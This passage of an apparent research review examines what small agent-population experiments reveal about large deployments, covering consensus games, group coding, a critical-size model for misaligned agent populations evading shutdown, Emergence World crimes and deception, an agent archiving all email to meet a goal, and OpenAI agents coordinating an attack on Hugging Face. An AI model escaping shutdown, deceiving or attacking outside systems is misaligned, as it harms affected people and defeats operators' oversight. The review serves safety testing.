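| Following a visible majority, *b* above the full-agreement threshold (De Marzo and colleagues, 2024) | ln *N* | 3.5 times as long |
| Naming game with 10,000 words (De Nobili and colleagues) | *N*^0.28 to *N*^0.61 | 16 to 420 times as long |
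| Drift with no preference (Tanaka) | *N* | 20,000 times as long |
| Following a visible majority, *b* below the threshold (De Marzo and colleagues, 2024) | Exponential | No full agreement in practice |

Tanaka's law for drift fitted experiments with both GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 fairly well. If it holds at larger sizes, a million agents with no preference would look undecided for as long as anyone is likely to watch them, even though 50 would soon agree. A slight preference changes this, because it comes to outweigh drift as the population grows.

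### When fifty agents can stand for a million

A simulation of 50 agents is a fairly good guide to a population of a million if repeated runs all end on the same option and the outcome stays the same with 200 and 1,000 agents. Both checks are needed because a group that agrees at one size may stop agreeing when it gets larger, and the result of a single run at each size may be due to luck rather than the agents' preference.

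When runs with 50 agents end in different outcomes, the split is a better guide to which outcome a larger population will favour than to how likely that outcome is. If 63 per cent of runs end on one word, a million agents in most of the naming games would almost certainly choose that word, not choose the other 37 per cent of the time. But it takes about 60 runs to tell a 63 per cent share from an even split with reasonable confidence, and about 400 for a 55 per cent share. Experiments with live agents rarely include that many runs. Bansal and colleagues, for example, ran each of their market experiments five times.

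A simulation of fifty agents is a poor test of whether a minority would survive in a large population, because a small group can lose its last dissenters by chance. This hardly matters for predicting which product most shopping agents will buy, but it could give the wrong answer about whether any agents will still follow an unsafe practice after the rest have dropped it.

All the results on which option wins at each group size come from games with two options, played by identical agents. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Ashery and colleagues in which 24 agents chose among ten names and still reliably converged. But more options give a group more ways to move from one convention to another, so thresholds from the two-word game may not carry over. Agents from different developers would also have different biases and different values of *b*, so a curve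 measured on one model would no longer describe a mixed population.

The tasks are also far simpler than most real work. In *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026), De Marzo says the 2024 experiments show "a basic ingredient is in place", but not that agents can already work together on complex tasks. The agents had no right answer to find and nothing to lose by agreeing. If one option were better, agents might resist a majority that had chosen the worse one, and *b* could be quite different.

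## Group ability and critical population size

Agreeing on a word takes no particular skill, so the naming games provide little evidence about whether larger groups do a job better. In experiments with harder tasks, mostly programming, extra agents have sometimes helped and sometimes interfered with each other. The effect of group size matters for safety as well as productivity, because if ability rises with numbers, a thousand agents may be able to do something dangerous that ten cannot.

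### Eighty agents and one game

In its game-building runs, Anthropic asked agents to write a text-based fantasy game for the web. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the whole group shared a forum and a code repository. Agents submitted changes as pull requests, which are proposals to merge new code into the main version of a program.

Larger groups of agents merged a smaller share of their pull requests in 12 hours. The share fell steeply between 10 and 80 agents for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the two oldest models. In groups of 80, agents on these models opened 876 and 980 pull requests and closed few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them.

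Newer models merged most of their work even in groups of 80. With Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, this was because the agents hardly worked together. Each kept to its own files, so few changes conflicted. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with a fair amount of shared code. Anthropic also tried assigning roles to teams and appointing one agent as chief executive, but neither made much difference. All the games were bad, so a high merge rate indicates orderly work but not a good product.

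A test with ten Opus 4.6 agents would have made a group of eighty look better than it was. The same test would have been less misleading for Opus 4.8, which suggests that a curve of ability against group size holds only for the model it was measured on. Older studies also disagree about the curve's shape. *Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2024) reported that as groups grew, quality rose slowly, then quickly, and then levelled off. In *AgentsNet* (2025), which used coordination puzzles such as electing a leader, the success rate of Gemini 2.0 Flash agents fell steadily from 20 agents onwards and was close to zero at 100.

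### A thousand agents on one program

The largest programming groups so far come from *Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026), a system without a lead agent. Each agent announces which part of the job it will take, builds and tests that part, merges it and picks another. All agents can read a shared board of findings, including approaches that failed.

Agents had six hours to rebuild an existing program from scratch, without internet access, by running the original and observing what it did. Hidden tests measured how much of the original's behaviour the copy reproduced. On the five hardest programs in the benchmark, a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent passed 19.3 per cent of the tests on average. Groups of 8, 32 and 128 agents passed 20.7, 26.5 and 28.8 per cent.

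The researchers used up to 1,024 agents for one of the programs, the document converter pandoc. The score was 33.9 per cent with one agent, 50.9 with 128 and 55.1 with 1,024. Each doubling up to 128 agents added about 2.4 points on average, and each doubling after that added about 1.4. The smaller gains may be partly due to the set-up, because the researchers started the agents one after another and the last of the 1,024 joined about an hour and three quarters into the run.

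Larger groups also organised themselves differently, although every agent had the same prompt apart from its name and the group size. In groups of 8, agents settled overlapping claims between themselves. In groups of 128, they chose reviewers by past experience and reused a merging procedure that two agents had worked out. With 1,024, several agents specialised in merging other agents' code, and an author could contact a few of them and hand the work to the first that answered. Zhan and colleagues picked these examples from the recordings, so they don't prove that smaller groups never do the same. But if such specialisation depends on size, a run with 8 agents will miss its benefits and any harm it could do.

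### The cost of extra agents

Comparisons between groups and single agents are easy to misread when the group also gets more computing power. In another Anthropic experiment, 45 cooperating Mythos Preview agents found 266 software flaws, while agents working separately found 21. The group used about four times as many tokens (the chunks of text that a model processes) and could search anywhere. If we count only the flaws in the code that both were told to search, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw.

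*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and way of organising the agents, all with the same total budget. In financial analysis, groups with a lead agent scored 80.8 per cent higher than a single agent, because members could study news, company filings and operations in parallel. In a Minecraft planning task, where each step depended on the one before, groups whose members worked separately scored 70 per cent lower than a single agent. Averaged over all groups and tasks, the difference between groups and single agents was close to zero.

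Coordination quickly uses up a fixed computing budget. Kim and colleagues estimate that *n* agents need about 2.72(*n* + 0.5)^1.724 turns in total, so doubling a large group more than triples the number of turns. They conclude that beyond three or four agents, each agent has too little of the budget left for its own reasoning. Agensh avoided this limit because every added agent brought its own computing power.

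Kim and colleagues also found that groups stopped helping once a single agent could solve more than about 45 per cent of a task set. The Agensh tasks fit this rule, since a single agent scored well below 45 per cent on them. But the threshold is uncertain. On a set of office tasks, one agent scored 62.9 per cent, and groups whose members debated still did slightly better. The evidence for the rule also weakened when the researchers accounted for having only six benchmarks. With extra computing, even a strong agent can do slightly better in a group. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports 88.8 per cent for one agent and 91.9 for four on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work.

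If one team gets too big, its agents can split up. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave teams of agents running a small Qwen model 12 hours on tasks that a program could score. On all four tasks where they tried very large teams, scores fell as the team grew from 64 to 100 agents. The best result from ten separate teams of ten beat that of one team of 100 by 8 to 30 per cent.

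The reason is partly statistical. If scores follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the best of *k* independent attempts will be roughly *μ* + *σ*√(2 ln *k*) when *k* is large. A hundred agents split into teams of ten get ten attempts instead of one, and each team still does better on average than a lone agent. The best team size varies from task to task. *AutoScientists* (2026) tried groups of 2, 4, 9 and 14 on three research tasks, and the largest was never the best. So a decline in the ability of one large team does not limit what a large population can do, at least where someone can pick out the best result.

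### The Allee effect

Warder Clyde Allee and E. S. Bowen found in 1932 that goldfish exposed to colloidal silver lived longer in a group than alone. Ecologists now call it an Allee effect when individuals do better in a larger population. The effect is weak if small populations still grow, only more slowly, and strong if populations below a critical size shrink.

A common equation for the strong effect, which *Multilateral governance of invasive alien species management* (2026) uses as part of a larger model, is

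d*x*/d*t* = *rx*(1 − *x*/*K*)(*x* − *A*)/*K*

Here *x* is the population, *r* sets the speed of growth, *K* is the largest population the habitat can support and *A* is the threshold. If *x* is below *A*, the last bracket is negative and the population dies out. The population grows if *x* is between *A* and *K*. People fighting an invasive species therefore don't have to remove every animal, since a population pushed below *A* will die out if no newcomers arrive.

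Several researchers have begun to apply such models to AI. Geist, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *The Ecology of AI Risk*, derived three indicators of AI risk from theoretical ecology. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, asked the narrower question of when a population of misaligned agents (agents pursuing goals that their developers did not intend) could grow without limit.

### Gains minus losses

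The model counts how many agents a population gains and loses, whatever the means. In each interval of length *τ*, the population loses a fraction *μ* of its members, for example because operators shut them down. A successful attempt at growth adds *κ* new agents for every existing one. If agents act independently and each succeeds with probability *q*, the population *N* follows

*τ* d*N*/d*t* = *N*(*κq* − *μ*)

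The population grows if *q* is greater than *μ*/*κ*, the break-even probability. The number of independent agents doesn't affect this condition because it multiplies gains and losses equally, so ten thousand agents would die out if ten would.

Cooperation changes this. Crawley and Tanaka replace *q* with *p*(*N*), the probability that *N* agents succeed in a joint attempt:

*τ* d*N*/d*t* = *N*(*κp*(*N*) − *μ*)

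To get a formula for *p*(*N*), they treat the task as a search through a branching tree of possible steps. Searching one level deeper solves a constant share of the cases that are still unsolved, but it multiplies the work by a constant factor. If *N* agents can do *N* times the work of one, then

*p*(*N*) = 1 − (1 − *p*₀)(*N*/*N*₀)^(−*β*)

where *p*₀ is the success rate at a tested size *N*₀. The exponent *β*, the collaboration gain, measures how quickly failures become rarer as agents join. Setting *p*(*N*) equal to the break-even probability, written *p*\*, and solving for *N* gives the critical population size:

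*N*\* = *N*₀ × [(1 − *p*₀)/(1 − *p*\*)]^(1/*β*)

Earlier critical sizes concerned consensus, whereas this one separates shrinking populations from growing ones.

In Crawley and Tanaka's hypothetical example, 16 agents succeed 10 per cent of the time, the break-even rate is 20 per cent and *β* is 0.035. The ratio in the brackets is 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. Raising it to the power 1/0.035 (about 28.6) gives about 28.9, and multiplying that by 16 gives a critical size of about 463 agents.

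The collaboration gain in this example is small. Each doubling of the population reduces the chance of failure by 2.4 per cent, so the success rate is 12.2 per cent with 32 agents, 18.3 per cent with 256 and 22.1 per cent with 1,000. A laboratory that tested 16 or 256 agents would expect the population to shrink, but a starting population of 500 of the same agents would be expected to grow.

### When extra agents add less

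The critical size depends heavily on how much useful work each extra agent contributes. Crawley and Tanaka tried four possibilities, keeping the other values from the example:

| Useful work as the population grows | Populations that grow |
|---|---|
| Rises in proportion to *N* | Above about 463 |
| Rises as *N*^0.72 | Above about 1,714 |
| Levels off, on a scale of 1,500 agents | Above about 550 |
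| Peaks at 1,500 agents, then falls | Between about 761 and 2,610 |

In the second row, doubling the number of agents increases the total work by about 65 per cent instead of 100, because some agents duplicate effort or spend time coordinating. In the third, a bottleneck such as a shared communication channel limits the total work, so growth is possible only if *β* exceeds about 0.026, however large the population.

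Congestion, in the last row, adds an upper limit because agents in a very large population hinder each other more than they help. A small drop in *β*, from 0.035 to 0.033, eliminates the range that allows growth. But Crawley and Tanaka point out that the upper limit applies only if congestion is unavoidable. If the surplus agents can stay idle or form separate groups, useful work levels off instead of falling. Wang and colleagues' tests of parallel teams suggest that agents can often split up, so the upper limit would be a poor safeguard.

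### Assumptions behind the threshold

Runaway growth in the model depends not only on a rising success rate but also on the assumptions that each success adds agents in proportion to the existing population and that there is always room for more. If each success added a fixed number of agents instead, losses would eventually overtake gains, and large populations would shrink.

The model also assumes that the loss rate is the same at every population size, although larger populations are presumably easier to detect. In the worked example, 1,000 agents succeed 22.1 per cent of the time, just above the break-even rate. If the loss rate were 11 per cent higher at that size, the population would stop growing. Crawley and Tanaka name scarcity and detection as possible extensions, and either could raise the threshold or remove it.

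The equation is also hard to apply to a single population because it describes an average. Suppose that a success doubles the population and that the population loses 20 per cent of its agents in every interval. A population of 1,000 then grows by about 2 per cent per interval on average. But two successes in ten attempts, about the expected number, would leave only around 540 agents. The average rises because a few lucky populations grow a great deal, while the typical one shrinks. The gap between the average and the typical population is smaller when gains and losses come in small steps.

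### What the benchmarks can support

Crawley and Tanaka checked their formula against OpenAI's published results for 1, 4 and 16 GPT-5.6 agents. They used two benchmarks, one on hard web searches and one on software security, with five reasoning settings for each. The curves fit reasonably well, but each is based on only three points, and the first fixes where the curve starts. Many other curves would pass close to the same points and then diverge in larger populations. OpenAI also did not report the number of trials or margins of error.

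The fitted values of *β* for the security benchmark range from 0.025 to 0.069. With the other values from the worked example, the critical size would be about 1,780 if *β* is 0.025 and 88 if it is 0.069. Neither benchmark measures whether agents can increase their own number, so even a precise *β* might not apply to that task. Crawley and Tanaka call the fits a consistency check that does not establish a scaling law.

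Nobody has observed growth of this kind. The model shows that harmless results from a small group are not enough to rule out growth in a larger one, if ability rises with numbers and the other assumptions roughly hold. It was partly a response to the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, but it does not show that any current population is near a threshold.

### Enlarging populations in steps

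Crawley and Tanaka propose population pacing, in which a laboratory would gradually enlarge a population in a controlled environment, measure how its success rate changes, and estimate the critical size before deploying more agents. The laboratory would also measure what works against the agents, such as how quickly operators shut down unauthorised ones. They call such tests ecological red teaming because the tests look for changes in population size, which most existing multi-agent tests keep fixed.

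The gap between tested and actual group sizes is already large. OpenAI's published security results stop at 16 agents, while OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes about 10,000 agents working simultaneously on a mathematical proof. The larger group was not necessarily dangerous, since the tasks differ, but the published security tests provide little evidence about a group of that size.

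Laboratories would have to repeat the measurements for each new model. In the worked example, raising the success rate of 16 agents from 10 to 15 per cent would cut the critical size from 463 to about 90. A deployment of 200 agents would be below the critical size with the old model and above it with the new one.

Increasing the population in small steps is safer than in large ones, but it makes changes in the success rate harder to detect. Distinguishing a 10 per cent success rate with 16 agents from a 12.2 per cent rate with 32 would take roughly 3,300 attempts at each size. Comparing 16 agents with 256 would take only about 270 attempts at each size, but 256 is more than half the critical size, and every attempt at that size uses 256 agents. Laboratories could run fewer attempts if they measured progress on parts of the task instead of complete successes, provided that progress on the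 parts predicts success on the whole.

Like other staged testing, pacing works best when one organisation controls all the agents. Crawley and Tanaka assume that the mix of agents stays the same as the population grows. In deployment, agents from several developers could work together, and each developer might have tested only its own agents.

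## Slow processes that short runs do not reach

Some changes in a laboratory population of agents take weeks or months to develop, no matter how many agents it has. Researchers may be able to fit such a change into a shorter experiment, depending on what makes it slow.

### Four kinds of slow process

Some processes are slow only because they need many interactions. Agents in the naming game must meet many times before they settle on a word, and pricing algorithms need many rounds to learn a strategy. If deployed agents meet once a day and need 50 meetings each to agree, agreement takes 50 days, but a simulation can run 50 rounds in an afternoon.

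Other processes move only as fast as events in the outside world. Developers release new base models, contracts come up for renewal, legislatures pass laws, and people slowly come to trust a service or lose interest in it. A simulation cannot speed these up, because it would have to contain events that have not happened yet. In 2025, the organisers of the AI Village had agents raise money for charity. They repeated the exercise in 2026 with better models and a similar number of hours, but the agents raised less. AI Village's *More capable AI, less money raised* (2026) attributes this partly to fading novelty and partly to the fact that people could no longer join the agents' chat. A longer fundraiser simulated in 2025 would not have shown the public getting used to AI agents.

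Memory, reputation and shared records also take time to build up. On day 12 of an Emergence World run, an agent called Lovely published a statistical analysis that cited four earlier papers by agents in the same town. A two-day run could hardly have produced it, because there would have been little to cite. Researchers can speed up this buildup when the records come from the agents' own activity, but not when they come from dealings with people.

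Selection changes a population even if no single agent changes. Companies keep the agents that perform well, drop the others and copy successful prompts. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) cites experiments with an evolving donor game, in which agents decide how much to give each other and the richest pass their strategies on to the next generation. Cooperation depended on the base model, and one model's population was better able to keep cooperating when agents could give up some of their own resources to punish others. A simulation can run through generations quickly, but the researchers have to decide what counts as success, and the customers and companies who decide this in deployment may reward something else.

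### How much of the process a run covers

Many gradual processes cover the same share of the remaining distance in every hour, as a hot drink does when it cools to room temperature. The time constant, *t*, is the time such a process needs to complete about 63 per cent of its course. After a run of length *T*, the completed share is

1 − exp(−*T*/*t*)

where exp is the exponential function. Take a 12-hour run and a process with a time constant of 90 days. *T* is 0.5 days, so *T*/*t* is about 0.0056 and exp(−0.0056) is about 0.9945. The run covers about 0.55 per cent of the process.

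| Time constant | 12-hour run | 15-day run | 30-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 39% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 10 days | 4.9% | 78% | 95% |
| 90 days | 0.55% | 15% | 28% |
| 1 year | 0.14% | 4.0% | 7.9% |

A slow change can be practically undetectable in a short run. Suppose that agents' habits raise a failure rate from 5 to 25 per cent, with a time constant of 90 days. After 12 hours, only about half a per cent of that change has happened, so the expected rate is 5.1 per cent. Telling that apart from 5 per cent would take more than half a million trials at each time point. For time constants of a year or more, field records such as the ten years of bot activity on Wikipedia are probably more useful than any experiment.

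Short runs cover more of a process that depends only on the number of interactions, because a simulation can run faster than real use. If it runs a hundred times faster, 12 hours of simulation represent 50 days of use and cover 43 per cent of the same process.

The formula is too optimistic for selection, because selection starts slowly and speeds up later. If an aggressive design of shopping agent starts at 1 per cent of the population and gains 20 per cent on its rivals every month, it will have 1.2 per cent after one month and about 8 per cent after a year, but will pass 50 per cent early in the third year. Someone who measured its share after a month would probably dismiss it.

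Early measurements can also make a problem look worse than it will be. In many episodes of Anthropic's experiment with three agents on one server, there was only sabotage at first, and the truce came later. Similarly, Li and colleagues found that new words and phrases made up a large share of Moltbook's vocabulary in the first days and a much smaller share afterwards. Some of that decline was unavoidable, since every phrase counts as new on the first day of a record.

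### Fifteen days in Emergence World

Emergence World is one of the few laboratory populations built to study slow change. It was developed by Emergence AI, which Fortune (2026) describes as an enterprise AI startup. It had five towns of ten agents each, with roles such as scientist, engineer or conflict mediator. The agents kept a record of events, a diary and a list of relationships, and they received live news and weather. They had more than 120 tools, including some for punching, stealing and arson, which the town's rules prohibited. They could change the rules by vote. Agents lost energy over time and died if they failed to renew it.

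In the company's announcement, Akkil and colleagues give the following results from one representative run of each town:

| Base model | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | Stable |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | Crimes still rising at the end |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | All dead within about four days |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | All dead within seven days |
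| Mixture of all four | 3 | 352 | Crimes levelled off when seven agents died |

A shorter run would have given a misleading picture of some of these towns. The Grok and Gemini towns both averaged about 46 crimes a day while their agents were alive, so an observer on day three could not have told from crime counts alone which town was about to die out. The GPT-5-mini town had almost no crime and would have looked peaceful until its agents began to die.

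Crime in the mixed town may have levelled off because seven agents had died, leaving fewer to commit it. Two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, had committed 91 per cent of the violent acts, thefts and arson that Akkil and colleagues break down by agent, and Mira cast the deciding vote for her own removal. They suggest that the behaviour had run its course or that the agents developed some restraint, but the deaths are a simpler explanation.

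The Claude town had no crime, but it had more confirmed cases of deception than any other town. The researchers checked agents' statements against the credit ledger and found 18 cases, mostly agents begging for credits while they still had some.

The study's best-known claim, that safe agents can pick up bad habits from others, is much stronger than the paper's figures support. The company writes in its announcement that Claude agents "adopted coercive tactics" in the mixed town, but the two Claude agents there committed only 3 violations in 8,168 actions, compared with none in the all-Claude town. Grok agents differed far more between towns, and in the opposite direction, with violations making up 4.6 per cent of their actions in their own town and 0.4 per cent in the mixed one. Neither comparison separates the influence of other agents from the effect of time, since the all-Grok town lasted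 only four days.

Akkil and colleagues also report that the towns had diverged within the first week and that their outcomes were "essentially fixed" by then. If so, most of the changes the experiment recorded happened fairly quickly. The experiment shows that a run of a few hours is too short, but it provides little evidence about changes that take months. Crime in the Gemini town rose at a nearly constant rate for all 15 days, which does not fit the stronger claim in the company's announcement that agent societies hit tipping points instead of declining gradually.

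### An attempt to rebuild the town

Hyland-Wood and colleagues tried to test Emergence AI's findings independently. They work for CoordX and designed the protocol that their paper recommends for controlling agents, so they have a stake in the results, but they registered their hypotheses in advance and published every run. Emergence AI had released its prompts and logs but not the program that ran the towns. Hyland-Wood and colleagues asked for the program in October 2026 and had no answer by the time they finished, so they wrote their own version.

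Their reading of the original logs suggests that agents died from lack of energy, not violence. Criminals gained nothing of value from crime, and nobody enforced the rules. The Grok town may therefore have collapsed more because agents forgot to recharge than because order broke down. In the rebuilt town, agents also died while they still had credits to pay for energy. An automatic backup recharge largely prevented these deaths.

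Results varied widely between runs with identical rules. Under one set of rules, the number of crimes in five runs of three simulated days ranged from 2 to 123. One agent, Anchor, whose profile included the instruction to "manufacture productive conflict", committed 90 per cent of all crimes in that study. When Emergence AI reran the original towns, the broad outcomes were the same, but its detailed figures come from one run of each town, so a difference of a hundred crimes between two towns could easily be due to chance.

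The rebuilt town is weak evidence that Grok agents are violent, because the researchers adjusted its rules until it behaved like the original. It also shows how hard it is to compress time, because speeding up one process without the others created a different town. To fit the experiment into two or three simulated days, the researchers made energy run down five times faster, but each agent still took one turn per simulated hour. Agents therefore had a fifth as many turns to find work and recharge before their energy ran out. All of them died in the first two trial runs, and the researchers had to add paid work shifts.

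### Months in the AI Village

The AI Village, run by the research initiative AI Digest, covers much more calendar time. According to AI Digest's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, agents pursued 16 goals over nine months, spending 20 to 80 hours on each. Every agent had its own computer, full internet access and a shared group chat. Up to 11 agents ran at once, at first for two hours each weekday and later for four.

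That schedule adds up to roughly 400 to 800 hours, or two to five weeks of continuous running. The agents had nine months in which the world around them could change, but much less time to interact and build up records. The village is therefore better suited to studying changes in the outside world than changes that depend on how many times the agents interact.

Its results are mostly observations of how agents handle real tasks. For example, Gemini 3 Pro met the goal of an empty inbox by archiving every email. Trends are harder to establish because the organisers kept changing the goals and the agents, and the village had hosted 19 models by the time of the report. If its agents worked together better in December than in April, the cause could be shared experience or newer models.

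A long run can also go wrong without any interaction between agents. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson had single agents run a simulated vending machine business, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee, over runs of more than 20 million tokens. Some models usually made a profit, but every model had runs that went wrong, for instance because the agent misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order, and agents rarely recovered. The failures did not clearly coincide with the model's working memory filling up.

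Long multi-agent experiments need a single-agent comparison. Emergence World had no town with a single inhabitant, so it is unclear whether the deaths of the GPT-5-mini agents were a system-level failure caused by how they interacted, or whether each agent would have neglected its energy even when living alone.

### Does Moltbook change its members?

Moltbook offers field evidence on a much larger scale, but two studies of its first weeks reached different conclusions. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected activity from 148,335 agents between 27 January and 28 February 2026 and concluded that agents converge on their communities' norms. Li and colleagues, whose data end on 8 February, found that agents hardly adapt to each other.

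To find norms, Feng and colleagues used a program to group similar posts within each of the 189 forums that had at least 100 posts. A language model then read the ten most typical posts in each group and judged whether they followed a clear norm. In 130 forums, at least one group did. This is good evidence that many forums have recognisable kinds of posts, but it doesn't show convergence, because the researchers pooled posts from the whole period and did not check whether they became more alike. A forum whose members all used the same template from the first day would pass the test.

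Li and colleagues measured change by dividing each active agent's posts into an earlier and a later half. Agents were as likely to move away from the platform's average content as towards it. The researchers also tested whether agents moved closer to their own posts that had earned the most votes. Shuffling the votes at random gave almost the same result, which suggests that votes had little effect. Commenting on another agent's post also did not make an agent's later posts more like that post.

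These findings are compatible. Feng and colleagues looked within forums, and about 86 per cent of the agents in their data took part in only one. An agent that adopts a forum's style with its first post and keeps it would contribute to a local norm but show no change over time.

The studies conflict more directly on rewards. Feng and colleagues found that 71 per cent of agents wrote posts less like their profile descriptions after their most popular post than before it, and they attribute this to the reward. But they had no comparison with what would have happened without the votes, and their data show that agents' activity drifted away from their descriptions during the first week anyway. Li and colleagues' shuffled votes provide such a comparison, so their result is more convincing on this point. However, it covers only the topics and wording of posts, so the test could have missed agents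 becoming more trusting or more careful with private data.

Li and colleagues' data end on 8 February, so they miss a flood of posts the next day, when agents published 356,389 posts for a token-trading scheme called mbc-20, 96 per cent of that day's total. Li and colleagues had seen an earlier wave of token posts, but they removed any post that appeared more than 1,000 times without variation. This is a sensible way to deal with spam, but it also removes an extreme form of agents behaving alike. Feng and colleagues' longer record includes the flood, and they found agents in other forums complaining about it. Those complaints are better evidence of norms than the groups of similar posts, because the agents were objecting to a specific breach.

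Neither study covers slow change well. Li and colleagues had 12 days of data, in which a process with a 90-day time constant would complete only about 12 per cent of its change. With so many agents, they might have detected even a small average shift, but not one that starts as slowly as selection does. Feng and colleagues had a full month of data, but nine of their ten sources stop by 11 February, so only one covers the later weeks.

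Agents on Moltbook may also have little reason to change. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) suggests that studies of agent societies disagree because some populations share a task with real consequences and others do not. The token scheme fits this explanation, since many agents started doing the same thing once there was something to gain. Deployed agents that handle money or compete for customers could therefore change more than Moltbook's agents did in the same number of weeks.

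### Waiting time and history

More short runs cannot always replace a long one. In 1988, the biologist Richard Lenski started 12 populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* from almost identical ancestors and kept them under the same conditions. Their food contained citrate, which this species normally cannot use when oxygen is present. After about 31,500 generations, one population evolved the ability to use it. Lenski and his colleagues then restarted that population from samples frozen along the way. Bacteria from later samples evolved the ability again more often than those from early ones. The ability depended on earlier changes that made it easier to evolve, as well as on a lucky mutation.

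The same could be true of agents. Twelve 15-day runs cover as many days as one 180-day run, but each short run starts with empty memories and no reputations. If a failure depends on trust or shared records that build up over the first hundred days, none of the short runs will produce it.

Researchers could copy Lenski's method by saving a population's memories and files at intervals and restarting several copies from each point. A failure that appears more often in copies from later points probably depends on accumulated history. Every restart would need the same base model, but developers retire models quickly. When Hyland-Wood and colleagues rebuilt Emergence World months after the original study, the version of Grok used in the violent town was no longer available.

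## Failures too rare for a small run

Some failures can happen by chance even in a small group of agents with a short history, but only very rarely. For example, two agents might misread each other in a way that happens once in a hundred million exchanges. A laboratory population will almost certainly not show this failure, though it may occur every day in the deployed ecosystem.

### The chance of seeing a failure

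Suppose that each interaction fails with probability *p* and that interactions do not affect one another. A single interaction goes well with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* interactions all go well with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

When *np* is small, this is very close to *np* itself.

If a failure occurs once per 100 million interactions, a run of 50 agents with 1,000 interactions each has a 0.05 per cent chance of showing it, because the run has only 50,000 interactions and *np* is 0.0005. A million deployed agents with 100 interactions each per day have 100 million interactions a day, so they produce about one such failure daily. The table gives the same comparison for other failure rates.

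| Failures per interaction | Chance that the 50-agent run shows one | Failures per day among a million agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 39% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 4.9% | 100 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.5% | 10 |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.05% | 1 |

A run of *n* interactions without failures still puts an upper limit on the failure rate. The limit is the rate *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 gives *np* ≈ −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, so the limit is about 3/*n* at 95 per cent confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 50,000 clean interactions, the limit is 6 per 100,000, which would mean 6,000 failures a day in the example deployment. Lowering the limit to one per 100 million would take 300 million clean interactions, equal to 6,000 runs of this size or three days of interactions in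 the deployment.

ChatGPT alone handles more than 2.5 billion messages a day, according to a figure cited in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026). At that volume, a behaviour with a one-in-a-million probability per message would appear about 2,500 times a day.

### When failures come in clusters

The formula treats every interaction as an independent trial, which is rarely accurate for a population of agents. Agents may share a base model and make the same error, or pass an error on to their contacts, so one failure makes others more likely.

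If the average rate were still one failure per 100 million interactions but failures came in bursts of 1,000, the example deployment would have a burst about once every 1,000 days. The 50-agent run's chance of catching the start of one would drop from 0.05 per cent to 0.00005 per cent. Even a year without failures in deployment would be weak evidence of safety, because the chance of seeing no burst in that time would be 69 per cent.

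An experiment with no failures also rules out less when its interactions are not independent. If something all the agents share, such as a prompt, decides whether a whole run goes well, then a run of 50,000 interactions counts as only one trial. After twenty runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 14 per cent of runs, however many interactions each run contained.

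US stock markets have a long record of rare, clustered events among automated traders. In an ultrafast price jump, or mini flash crash, a stock's price moves at least 0.8 per cent in one direction within 1.5 seconds, usually too fast for a person to step in. According to *The October 2014 United States Treasury bond flash crash*, Johnson and colleagues reported in a 2013 paper that 18,520 of these jumps occurred between 2006 and 2011. That is roughly 12 to 15 per trading day.

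Johnson and colleagues attributed the jumps to a new "all-machine phase", in which trading programs react to each other faster than people can. *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes* (Braun, Fiegen and colleagues, 2018) tested this explanation on 5,529 jumps from 2007 and 2008. In nearly 60 per cent of them, a single order that a person could have placed had moved the price by at least 0.5 per cent. That study's data recorded times only to the nearest second, but *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) used much finer data and also found that a brief shortage of buy or sell offers was the more likely cause.

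So the record may contain less evidence of machines reacting to machines than its reputation suggests. If one large order in a thin market is enough to cause a jump, researchers could reproduce it with a handful of simulated traders, but a chain reaction between many trading programs would be much harder.

Jumps in stock prices clearly cluster, whatever the cause. Henrichs and colleagues found 1,461 jumps in 100 stocks in 2021, an average of about six per trading day. If jumps were independent, a day with 30 would almost never happen, but 492 happened on 28 January, 444 of them in the shares of American Airlines. They link the surge to that month's short squeeze, in which rising prices forced traders who had bet against certain stocks to buy them back.

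The rate of jumps also differs greatly between stocks. Braun and colleagues counted 124 jumps for Goldman Sachs in 2008 and nine for Apple, which had far more offers waiting at each price. A simulation that accurately modelled Apple could therefore have underestimated the rate for Goldman Sachs by a factor of about 14.

### One founder among tens of thousands

The OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 grew out of a rare event that affected many agents. The fullest independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and its investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days.

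On 8 July, OpenAI started experiments with tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work separately. That evening, one agent set up a shared message board. More than 50 agents were using it within a few hours. By 13 July, about 1,200 had taken part, including some from batches that OpenAI launched on 10 and 11 July. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

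A 30-agent run would probably have missed all of this. METR does not give the exact number of agents, but if there were, for illustration, 30,000 agents and only one founder, a 30-agent run would have a 0.1 per cent chance of including the founder. Without a founder, there would be no board to join, and the 30 agents would work separately, as intended.

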